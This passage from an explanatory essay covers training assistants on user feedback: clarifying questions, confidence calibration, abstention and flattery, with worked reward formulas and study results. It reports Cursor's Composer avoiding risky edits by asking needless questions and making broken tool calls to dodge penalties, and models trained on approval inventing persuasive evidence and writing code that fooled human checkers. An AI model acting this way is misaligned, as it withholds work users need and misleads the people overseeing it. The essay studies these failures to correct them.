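Here $o$ is the user's reply, $y$ is the assistant's output, and $U(y)$ is the value of that output to the user. The first term is the best result the assistant can expect after hearing the reply, averaged over the possible replies. The second is the best it can expect without asking. When 70% of users mean the sales report, the value of asking is $1-0.7=0.3$, which exceeds the penalty of 0.2.

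A question has no value by this measure if the answer can't change the assistant's choice, even if it reveals a lot about the user. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers can't affect the choice, but asking when they need to arrive can. The formula assumes the user answers honestly, so it is less useful for requests that may have a harmful purpose.

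### Why ratings teach guessing

Developers usually collect preferences by showing annotators a conversation and having them rank several possible next replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models guess what a user means instead of asking. Annotators don't see how the conversation would continue after each reply, so a complete answer looks better to them than a clarifying question, even if the answer rests on a guess.

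Suppose annotators score a right answer 1, a wrong answer 0 and any question 0.3, because they can see that a question is sensible but gives them nothing yet. Training on those scores favours guessing whenever the most likely reading has a probability above 0.3. Under the rule above, the assistant should ask whenever that probability is 0.8 or lower. Thumbs-up ratings probably have the same bias, since a user who answers a question and then gets a good summary is more likely to rate the summary than the question.

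Zhang and colleagues call their explanation speculative, but their remedy doesn't depend on it being complete. They continue the conversation for another exchange and judge the first reply by the result. The annotator answers the clarifying question, sees the model's final answer, and only then says whether it was what they wanted.

Suppose three people ask the same question and each means something different. A direct answer satisfies one of them and scores 1/3. A good clarifying question lets the assistant answer all three correctly and scores 1. A bad question might still satisfy only one person, which ties with the direct answer, and the direct answer wins ties because it saves the user a turn. Zhang and colleagues turned these scores into preference pairs and trained on them with DPO.

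The users were simulated, but their questions came from real Google searches. Human annotators had recorded several acceptable answers to each question, and each answer represented one user who wanted it. In the tests, GPT-4 wrote the users' replies. The table shows F1 scores, which are higher when a system gives the answers users wanted and lower when it gives others.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
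|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, with an ordinary reward model ranking the questions | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always ask, with final answers deciding the ranking | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Ask or answer, with final answers deciding the ranking | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Judging questions by the final answer beat the ordinary reward model by about 5 points, the paper's headline 5% gain. But that gain is for models that ask a question every time, and the F1 score doesn't penalize them for asking. Models that could choose whether to ask improved much less.

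Some of the gain may also come from the simulation. Llama 2's score on questions with only one accepted answer rose from 25.4 to 38.3 when it always asked a clarifying question. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions help even when nothing is ambiguous. But the simulated user's replies may have contained hints, since GPT-4 was given the correct answer before it wrote them. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow down the possible answers without containing the correct one.

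The method taught models what to ask far more successfully than when to ask. The Llama 2 model that could choose between answering directly and asking a clarifying question chose only slightly better than chance. It answered 44% of questions directly and scored 24.3 on F1, while a version that asked equally often but at random scored 23.4. Its choices matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It did somewhat better at identifying when its own direct answer would be right (61.9% against 55.4%).

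### Asking what users can answer

Bug reports often leave out several details, and a programmer will answer only a limited number of questions about them. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which questions are worth asking. They used 500 bug reports from SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software. They had GPT-5 rewrite the reports without certain kinds of information, such as the error message or the steps that reproduce the fault. In a sample of 700 rewritten reports, a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

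Error information seemed to matter most to the agent, though the confidence intervals overlap, so the order of importance is uncertain. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that people don't usually leave out the most useful information. They write that 65% of the vaguest reports lacked a description of the expected behaviour and 33% lacked error information, but their table reverses these percentages. If the table is right, people most often omit the information that seemed to matter most to the agent.

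The person also has to know the answer. Someone who reports a bug can normally paste in an error message, but few could say what order the program's internal components run in. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't.

They used these findings to train CLARITI, a small model that asks all its questions before a separate coding agent starts work. Its reward is the average of four scores:

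- the share of questions that the shortened report doesn't already answer
- the share that are specific to this bug and don't repeat each other
- the share that the full report can answer
- the estimated importance of the information they request.

A set of questions that fails an early check gets no credit, because otherwise the model could score well on answerability by asking for facts it had already read. The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 reports, with a simulated user that answered from the full report.

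| Source of questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Agent given the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI leads GPT-5 by only three bugs, so the two perform about equally well. CLARITI's useful advantage is that it needed 41% fewer questions. In one case, GPT-5 asked only questions whose answers weren't in the full report, and CLARITI asked none.

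Many of CLARITI's questions are still wasted. The full report contained answers to only about 37% of them, about the same share as for GPT-5, and a real user would have had to puzzle over the rest. It's also unclear why the training works. Without the answerability score, success fell to 24.4%, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute to unanswerable questions cluttering the agent's instructions. But the answerable share fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too small a change to explain a 12-point drop in success.

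### When people can stop answering

M R and colleagues trained an assistant to find out as much as possible from a limited number of questions. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and turned the rest into an ordinary request for an image. The assistant, based on the small model Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user who knew the whole description but revealed only what it asked about. It then wrote instructions for an image generator. Its reward was the share of the $k$ hidden details that these instructions $y$ contained:

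$$r=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\chi_i(y),$$

where $\chi_i(y)$ is 1 if detail $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't.

When the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. When it couldn't ask anything, the share was about the same before training (14.8%) and after (13.6%), so it had learned to ask better questions, not to guess better. When the trained assistants could decide when to stop asking, they stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less on average. Practising with simulated users who might quit at any moment didn't make an assistant clearly better at handling such users.

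M R and colleagues then tested the assistant in a preregistered study with 76 paid participants. Each participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they wanted. They did this six times, three with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one.

With the trained assistant, people answered an average of 2.81 questions per round and finished in 440 seconds, compared with 4.90 questions and 534 seconds with the untrained one. The trained assistant's images also ended up closer to the photograph. On a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, the average improvement over the participant's first request was 0.016 with training and 0.0085 without. Both improvements are small, and the researchers didn't establish that people were happier with the results.

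The trained assistant asked fewer questions, but the average exchange grew from 195 to 267 words because each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer. An assistant can always reduce its number of questions by combining several into one, and developers who reward a low count should expect this. The test also doesn't show whether the assistant knows when to ask, because it asked a question at every turn and the participants decided when to stop.

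### Comparing a question with going ahead

A task can go well after a question without the question having helped. CLEAT therefore trains an agent by running the same moment both ways. From one point in a conversation, with the same hidden user goal, the agent continues several times after asking a particular question and several times without being made to ask it. The estimated value of question $z$ is the difference between the average results:

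$$\hat g(h,z)=\bar U_{\text{ask about }z}-\bar U_{\text{go ahead}}.$$

If the agent succeeds in three of four attempts after asking about the travel date and in two of four without asking, the question has a value of 0.25. If it later learns to find the date in the user's calendar and succeeds in three of four attempts without asking, the question's value falls to zero. Huang and colleagues therefore keep re-estimating these values while the agent trains. A small added model learns to predict them, and the system asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. When the researchers stopped updating this predictor early in training, results fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six tests.

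They trained Qwen3-4B this way and compared it with other methods, using simulated users. Its success rate on a travel-planning test was 63.7%, against 50.5% for the next best method. On IN3, a test that mixes vague and complete instructions, it correctly judged whether to ask 84.0% of the time, up from 65.7% for the untrained model.

Yet it recovered only 67.6% of the missing details on IN3, weighted by importance. On a separate test of requests with missing information, it resolved every missing point in 34.9% of cases. Many agents evidently learn to recognize a vague request before they learn how to find out what the user meant. A developer who measures only whether the assistant asked would count "Could you tell me more?" as a success. Checking only final answers can also miss the problem, since 48.4% of them were right on the second test, including some where the agent had left a missing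 point unresolved.

### Asking early in a long task

An agent that works for an hour can also ask at the wrong time. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 tasks that lacked some information, then supplied it at set points in the work. The agents didn't have to ask for it, so the experiment measures only how much the information helps at each point. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Goal" means what the user wanted the agent to produce, and "input" means which data it should use.

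| Test and missing information | Given at the start | After 10% of the work | After 50% | After 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Tool use, input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Software, goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Software, input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal early was almost as good as having it from the start, but learning it halfway through hardly helped. By then, agents had often committed to the wrong approach. Information about the input lost its value more gradually, perhaps because agents could find some of it themselves.

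In the software tasks tested by Gulati and colleagues, clarification that arrived after 90% of the work still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71 when it was about the goal, and from 0.63 to 0.75 when it was about the inputs. This contradicts the claim in their abstract that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. The clearest harm was in the tool-use tasks, where information about the inputs lowered success from 0.33 to 0.25, but each result is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model. It's safer to conclude that an agent should check the goal before it does much work, and that a late question can still be worth asking.

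The researchers also tested three models that were free to ask questions, in 100 sessions each of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three, so the rates may be out of date. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but the label fits poorly because every task had something missing and the model asked nothing in nearly half of the sessions. Claude succeeded more often (11% against 3%) despite asking less, but the two models differ in too many ways for this to show that its questions were better.

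### Well-cited answers to the wrong question

Deep research agents search the web and write long reports with citations. A user may wait some time for a report before learning that the agent misunderstood the request. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) begins with two weeks of queries from three junior researchers who used such an agent. In 176 of the 203 cases where they reworded a query, the final version contained something missing from the first. The addition was often the scope of the question, such as a place or period (45% of these cases), or the correct technical term (37%).

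The team then removed the same kinds of detail from queries in existing tests and gave both versions to three agents. The table shows how the agents handled the vaguest versions in ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions. The last column gives the share of the original question's requirements that their answers met, from 0 to 1, first for complete queries and then for vague ones.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing | Score |
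|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | 0.79 → 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | 0.61 → 0.22 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 0.84 → 0.33 |

Some of this loss is inevitable, since an agent can't know which detail the researchers removed. But the agent could have said that something was missing, and mostly it didn't. If the test counted a run that ended in a question as an answer, that run would also have scored close to zero, which may explain part of GPT-5.4's loss. Tests that score this way can repeat the annotators' mistake of treating a sensible question as a failed answer.

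In one example, the original query was about using an inhaled drug to stop bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who were coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Readers can't detect such a change from the citations, because the share that supported the agent's claims didn't fall significantly in the two agents for which Wen and colleagues checked them.

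In three of the four kinds of vague query, answers that came with a stated assumption lost more quality than those from agents that didn't notice the vagueness. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents state assumptions mainly when a query is badly unclear, so these were probably harder cases to begin with. The comparison also leaves out the user's chance to read the assumption and correct the agent, which is what makes stating it useful.

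### When asking is the safe option

Training can also make an assistant ask questions too often. Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor found this while training Composer on live use. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits to people's code. Composer could be penalized for edits that users disliked but not for code it never wrote, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions.

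Cursor wanted Composer to ask about ambiguous requests and to be less eager to edit. But because of a quirk in the reward, asking more questions never became a bad idea, and the rate of edits would have kept falling steeply. Engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, and the rate then stabilised. Jackson and colleagues don't describe the quirk exactly or publish the new reward.

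Suppose, for example, that the assistant receives a reward of 1 for an edit the user keeps, −1 for an edit the user rejects, and 0 for asking a question. If the user keeps the edit with probability $q$, the average reward for editing is $q-(1-q)=2q-1$. This is negative when $q$ is below 0.5, so asking then has the higher average reward.

| Request | Edit now | Ask, then edit | Ask, then never edit |
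|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and easy ($q=0.9$) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Clear but hard ($q=0.4$) | −0.2 | −0.2 | **0** |
| Ambiguous ($q=0.4$, rising to 0.9 after the reply) | −0.2 | **0.8** | 0 |

The reward gives the right result for the ambiguous request. For the clear but hard one, the user's reply gives the model no useful information, so $q$ remains 0.4 and the model's best option is to keep asking questions. Even on the easy request, the model has no reason to avoid a pointless question. Asking is never penalized, so it is the better choice whenever an edit is likely to fail. Composer's broken tool calls had become more common for much the same reason, because they let it avoid a penalty on difficult tasks.

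Now suppose that each question reduces the reward by 0.1 and leaving a needed edit undone reduces it by 0.5. Asking and never editing gives a reward of −0.6 in all three rows, so it is always the worst choice. The model should edit at once when the request is clear, because asking first would reduce its reward to 0.7 on the easy task and −0.3 on the hard one. For the ambiguous request, asking and then editing still gives 0.7, compared with −0.2 for guessing. The penalties have to be about the right size, because if each question reduced the reward by 1.1, the model would guess even at the ambiguous request.

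### What people do with a question

Composer's questions went to real programmers, and the image study had 76 human participants. The other experiments used scripts or language models as users, or gave the agent no reply. Simulated users rarely get bored, misread a question or close the window. They also tend to give unusually helpful replies, as Li and colleagues found when they compared simulated and real feedback.

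A company with live data can see whether people answer the assistant's question, ignore it or abandon the task. These reactions affect when the assistant should ask. If 10% of users leave when the assistant asks something, and leaving is worth 0 to them, the value of asking drops from 0.8 to 0.7. The assistant should then guess whenever the most likely reading of a request has a probability above 0.7. If 30% leave, the threshold falls to 0.5. Jackson and colleagues don't report what share of programmers answered Composer's questions, so we can't tell from Cursor's account where the threshold should be for coding.

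Past corrections help with the other half of the calculation, the probability $p$ that the assistant's guess is right. The assistant can learn from them even if it has never asked a clarifying question. If 1,000 people ask for a summary with two reports open, the assistant always picks the sales report, and 300 of them reply that they wanted the audit, then $p$ is at most about 0.7. It may be lower, since some people won't notice the mistake or bother to complain.

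Users' replies to clarifying questions are harder to interpret. If the assistant asks which report to summarise, a user who names one and then copies the summary probably found the question worthwhile. A user who answers "either" didn't need the question, and one who pastes the original request again may be pointing out that the request already contained the answer. Someone who leaves may be annoyed, or may have realised from the question that they needed something else. Counting every departure as a failure would teach the assistant to guess instead of asking, but ignoring departures would hide the cases where the question annoyed the user.

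A company can test whether asking helps by picking requests near the threshold, having the assistant ask a random half of the users a clarifying question and answer the rest directly, and comparing how many in each group end up with something they keep. It can't use CLEAT's comparison because the same person can't go through the same interaction twice under identical conditions. The company has to count users who left without answering the question. Otherwise, asking will look more helpful than it was, because the least patient users will be missing from that group.

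## Learning to express doubt about facts

A clarifying question doesn't help when the user doesn't know the answer either. A user who hasn't opened the audit report won't know that the figure of 14 irregularities is doubtful unless the assistant says so. The assistant can state its confidence, for example by saying it is about 70% sure. It can also abstain, which means declining to answer, usually with some form of "I don't know".

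An assistant's expressions of doubt are of little use unless they are more common when it is likely to be wrong. Calibration is the match between how confident an assistant is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated assistant says it is 70% sure, it is right about 70% of the time.

### Measuring calibration

Researchers usually ask a model for an answer and a confidence, group the answers by confidence, and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

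| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0 points |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. In this case it is $0.2\times0+0.3\times15+0.5\times15=12$ points.

That figure depends on where the researcher draws the boundaries between groups. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, therefore rely mainly on the Brier score, which needs no groups. It is the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If an answer's real chance of being right is $q$, the expected score for stating $p$ is

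$$(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

This is lowest when $p=q$, so a model can't improve its score by exaggerating or by false modesty.

A well-calibrated model can still leave the user unable to tell which answers are wrong. If a model is right on 75% of questions and claims 75% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers look equally certain. A second measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence carries no information and 1 if every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. In its example of weak separation between right and wrong answers, a model that abstains to cut its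 error rate from 25% to 5% would have to withhold more than half of its right answers. A company selling a useful assistant has reason to avoid losing that many, and the same paper finds that most leading models rarely decline to answer.

### Measurements on 2026 models

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked recent models to read values from pictures of charts and tables and to state their confidence. Each model answered 102 questions.

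| Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9% | 96.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.7% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated on charts, but Sánchez also gave it a harder test, in which it had to find and combine facts from a folder of financial documents. It gave 123 answers with at least 90% confidence. Its average confidence in these was 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. Its confidence hardly changed from the chart test while its accuracy fell by 14 points, so it probably did well on charts in large part because they were easy. The document test had only 41 questions, which each model answered three times, and an audit of the automatic grader found that several of the study's conclusions depended on how the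 grader marked answers.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some were unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly reports 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is newer than several models that beat it. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, because $q(1-q)$ shrinks as a model becomes more reliable, so part of the leaders' advantage is simply that they got more questions right.

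Models can also forecast their own success at research. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. Its forecasts had an AUC of 0.714, near the bottom of the range for ordinary factual questions. That is respectable for unsolved problems, but a user who relied on the forecasts would often pick the wrong problem.

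### Why tests reward guessing

Some of these errors start in pre-training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has barely seen one can't distinguish it from the 364 alternatives. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pre-trained model's rate of false statements must be at least roughly twice its error rate at sorting true statements from false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect the model to invent at least 20% of birthdays.

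Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine, including MMLU-Pro, IFEval and SWE-bench, give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a false statement. A developer who uses these scores to choose between checkpoints will tend to choose one that guesses when unsure.

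Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the test's instructions. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has a positive expected score only if $p>t$. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) Because the threshold is in the instructions, a single model can do well at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. The argument for this remedy is mathematical, not experimental. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

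### When users miss the error

Kalai and colleagues remark that people learn the value of expressing uncertainty from life outside school, where bluffing has consequences. An assistant might learn the same lesson from live use, since real users lose time or money when an answer is wrong. But the company training the assistant can penalise only the errors it hears about.

Suppose that a right answer scores 1 and an error that the user notices costs 3. An error that nobody notices scores 0, and so does an admission of ignorance. If users notice a share $n$ of errors, an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an average score of $p-3n(1-p)$. The assistant should then answer only when

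$$p>\frac{3n}{1+3n}.$$

If users notice every error, the confidence threshold for answering is 75%, the same as in Kalai and colleagues' test. If they notice one in five, it falls to 37.5%. An assistant that is 50% sure of the audit figure would lose 1 point on average by answering in the first case but gain 0.2 in the second.

The assumed score of 0 for a missed error may be too low, since a user who doesn't notice an error may well be pleased with the answer, like the simulated customers who thanked an agent that had failed. The last column shows the threshold if missed errors score 1, the same as right answers.

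| Share of errors users notice | Threshold if missed errors score 0 | Threshold if missed errors score 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 20% | 37.5% | None: always answer |

With these scores, if users notice fewer than a quarter of errors and reward the rest, an assistant never scores better by admitting ignorance than by guessing. The effect is strongest on subjects users know least about. Programmers can run the code they receive, but few people can check the dose of an unfamiliar medicine, so an assistant could learn from the same feedback to be careful about code and to guess about medicine.

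In principle, a company could correct for this by raising the penalty. If users notice one error in five, a penalty of 15 for each noticed error has the same average effect as a penalty of 3 for every error, and restores the 75% threshold. The company would need to know what share of errors users miss in each subject, which it could estimate by having experts check a random sample of answers. Training would also become noisier, because it would depend mostly on a few heavily weighted complaints, some of which could be mistaken.

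### How people respond to doubt

The calculation counts an honest "I don't know" as neutral, but people may mark doubt down. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined public sets of human preferences that developers had used to train a reward model. Hedges such as "I think" or "perhaps" appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of preferred ones. Expressions of certainty such as "I'm sure" were also slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters preferred plain statements with no marker of doubt or certainty.

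These differences are small, and raters who preferred unhedged answers may sometimes have been rejecting errors rather than hedging. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to express their confidence, 32% of hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of confident ones. Their test of the reward model avoids this problem by leaving out the answer. They gave the model a question about a capital city and only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. A model trained on those scores would learn to avoid expressing doubt, whether or not the doubt was justified.

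The preference for plain statements matters because readers take them as confident. In a trivia game, participants relied on plain replies nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on replies that claimed certainty. When a reply contained a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Other participants played 50 rounds with an assistant that made five overconfident errors in the first 20. Its wording was reliable in the later rounds, but these participants made the right choice in only 86% of them. A group that had instead seen five right answers with needless hedges recovered to 98%. Each group had only 25 people and the models date from 2023, but the result suggests that misplaced confidence can damage trust for longer than misplaced doubt.

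People are also poor at judging an assistant's accuracy from its explanations. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed participants answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each was to be right. Participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than chance. The models' internal probabilities for the same answers reached 0.75 to 0.78, so these probabilities contained useful information that the models' wording didn't convey. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at spotting errors.

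Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if each explanation opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" to match the model's internal confidence. People's trust moved closer to the model's real accuracy, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because most lacked the knowledge to do better. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning is more useful to someone who can act on it, for instance by opening the audit report.

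#### Training on approval

Raters who can't spot errors may also train a model to produce errors that are harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to earn human approval and had people judge the results. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each argument. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and they could run it with their own test cases. The table shows how often judges accepted wrong output.

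| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, automatic stand-in for human judges | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points while the share of correct output barely changed. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In programming, a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed its two simplest tests, because the students' own checks were usually simple too. The trained models wrote tangled programs that passed the students' tests but failed harder ones. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes. When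 Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

The models had only about 7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and had to answer every time, so the experiment can't show whether approval training makes an assistant abstain less. It does show that ordinary training on approval can lower $n$, the share of errors that people notice. In the programming task, the share fell from about 70% to 52%. Under the scoring above, that would lower the threshold for answering from 68% to 61%, so a model that gets better at sounding right would gain more from guessing.

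### Remedies that use live data

#### Corrections that someone can check

If a user corrects the assistant by saying that the auditors found 12 irregularities, and the audit confirms it, the company training the assistant has a verified error and the right answer. If nothing confirms it, the user may be the one who is mistaken. The best lesson from a verified correction is usually a habit, such as rereading the document before quoting a figure, because the figure itself is unlikely to help other users. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) in which teaching many new facts through fine-tuning reduced hallucination at first but increased it later.

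OpenAI has tested models on live conversations that users flagged for factual errors, though this doesn't establish that it trained on them. According to The Verge (2026), the company says that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations of this kind. As in OpenAI's mental health tests, the comparison favours the new model because it uses conversations where an earlier one had failed. The test also leaves out errors that users never noticed.

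#### Rewards for admitting ignorance

A developer can give "I don't know" a positive score during training. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.3, the model should answer only when it is more than 30% likely to be right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate abstention rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

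*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) went further, scoring an abstention as highly as a right answer and checking answers against retrieved documents. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. For every 100 questions, it gave about 18 right answers and 27 wrong ones, while the original model gave at most about 22 right and 78 wrong. Training thus prevented many errors with the loss of few right answers, though the model was still wrong more often than right when it answered. A model that always abstained would get a perfect score under this reward, so developers also have to check that it still answers the questions it can. The results in both papers come from benchmarks, where the right answers were already known.

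#### Rewards that score stated confidence

Training can also reward the confidence itself. The Brier score alone would be a bad reward, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding a point for a right answer fixes this:

$$r=y-(p-y)^2.$$

If the model states its real chance of being right, $q$, its expected reward is $q^2$. This rises with $q$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Damani and colleagues on training models to reason about their uncertainty, using rewards that depend on more than whether the answer is right. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used the Brier score only to test finished models.

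Live feedback would be a poor source of $y$ for this reward. If a company counts every answer without a complaint as right, the apparent accuracy is $1-n(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of answers that are right and $n$ is the share of errors that users notice. If 60% of answers are right and users notice one error in five, the apparent accuracy is 92%. The reward would then train the model to claim 92% confidence in answers that are wrong 40% of the time. Experts or documents would have to supply $y$ instead, at least for a random sample of answers.

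#### Waiting for the outcome

Some answers prove right or wrong later, when a program crashes or a forecast can be checked. Cursor already rewards its model in live use based on whether people keep an edit, but it mostly checks within an hour. Sharma and colleagues found low ratings after users had acted on Claude's distorted advice. Those ratings could also serve as a training signal, but nobody in the study trained a model on them. However, a company may have replaced the model by the time a late outcome is known, and the users who report back are unlikely to be typical.

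#### Sending doubtful answers elsewhere

An assistant that doubts an answer can search for it or pass the question to a person. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −3, while searching deducts 0.1 and leads to a right answer 90% of the time. Searching then scores $0.9-0.3-0.1=0.5$ on average. Answering directly with confidence $p$ scores $4p-3$ on average, so the assistant should search whenever its confidence is below 87.5%.

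This rule works only if confidence drops when an answer is likely to be wrong. On Sánchez's document questions, it would have sent none of GPT-5.6 Sol's 123 highly confident answers for checking, although 21 of them were wrong. Search can also fail. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder in an offline test, all six models tested made 1.6 to 3.2 times as many tool calls and became 4 to 18 points less accurate. In live use, OpenAI already makes a similar handover by moving sensitive ChatGPT conversations to safer models, but the trigger is a risk to the user rather than doubt about a fact.

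## Flattery, manipulation and malicious ratings

A user can understand an answer, rate it honestly and still reward advice that will hurt them. The rating records how the answer seems when it arrives, but many answers turn out to be good or bad only later. Suppose a user plans to leave their job and open a café, and shows the assistant a budget in which the rent is higher than the likely takings. A candid answer points this out, while a flattering one calls the plan brave and well thought out. Of 100 people in this position, perhaps 80 would give the flattering answer a thumbs-up and 60 the candid one. Training on these ratings would teach the assistant to flatter, even if the company recorded every rating correctly.

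Developers normally combine ratings with other reward signals. If $u$ is the score from ratings, $m$ is the combined score from everything else and $w$ is the weight on ratings, the total reward is

$$r=wu+(1-w)m.$$

Suppose the other signals score the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.4. The flattering answer is ahead by 0.2 on ratings and behind by 0.1 on the other signals, so it gets the higher total when $0.2w>0.1(1-w)$, or when the weight on ratings, $w$, is above 1/3. A fairly small change in the weights can therefore reverse how a model handles a whole class of requests, even if nobody at the company wanted it to flatter people.

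### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

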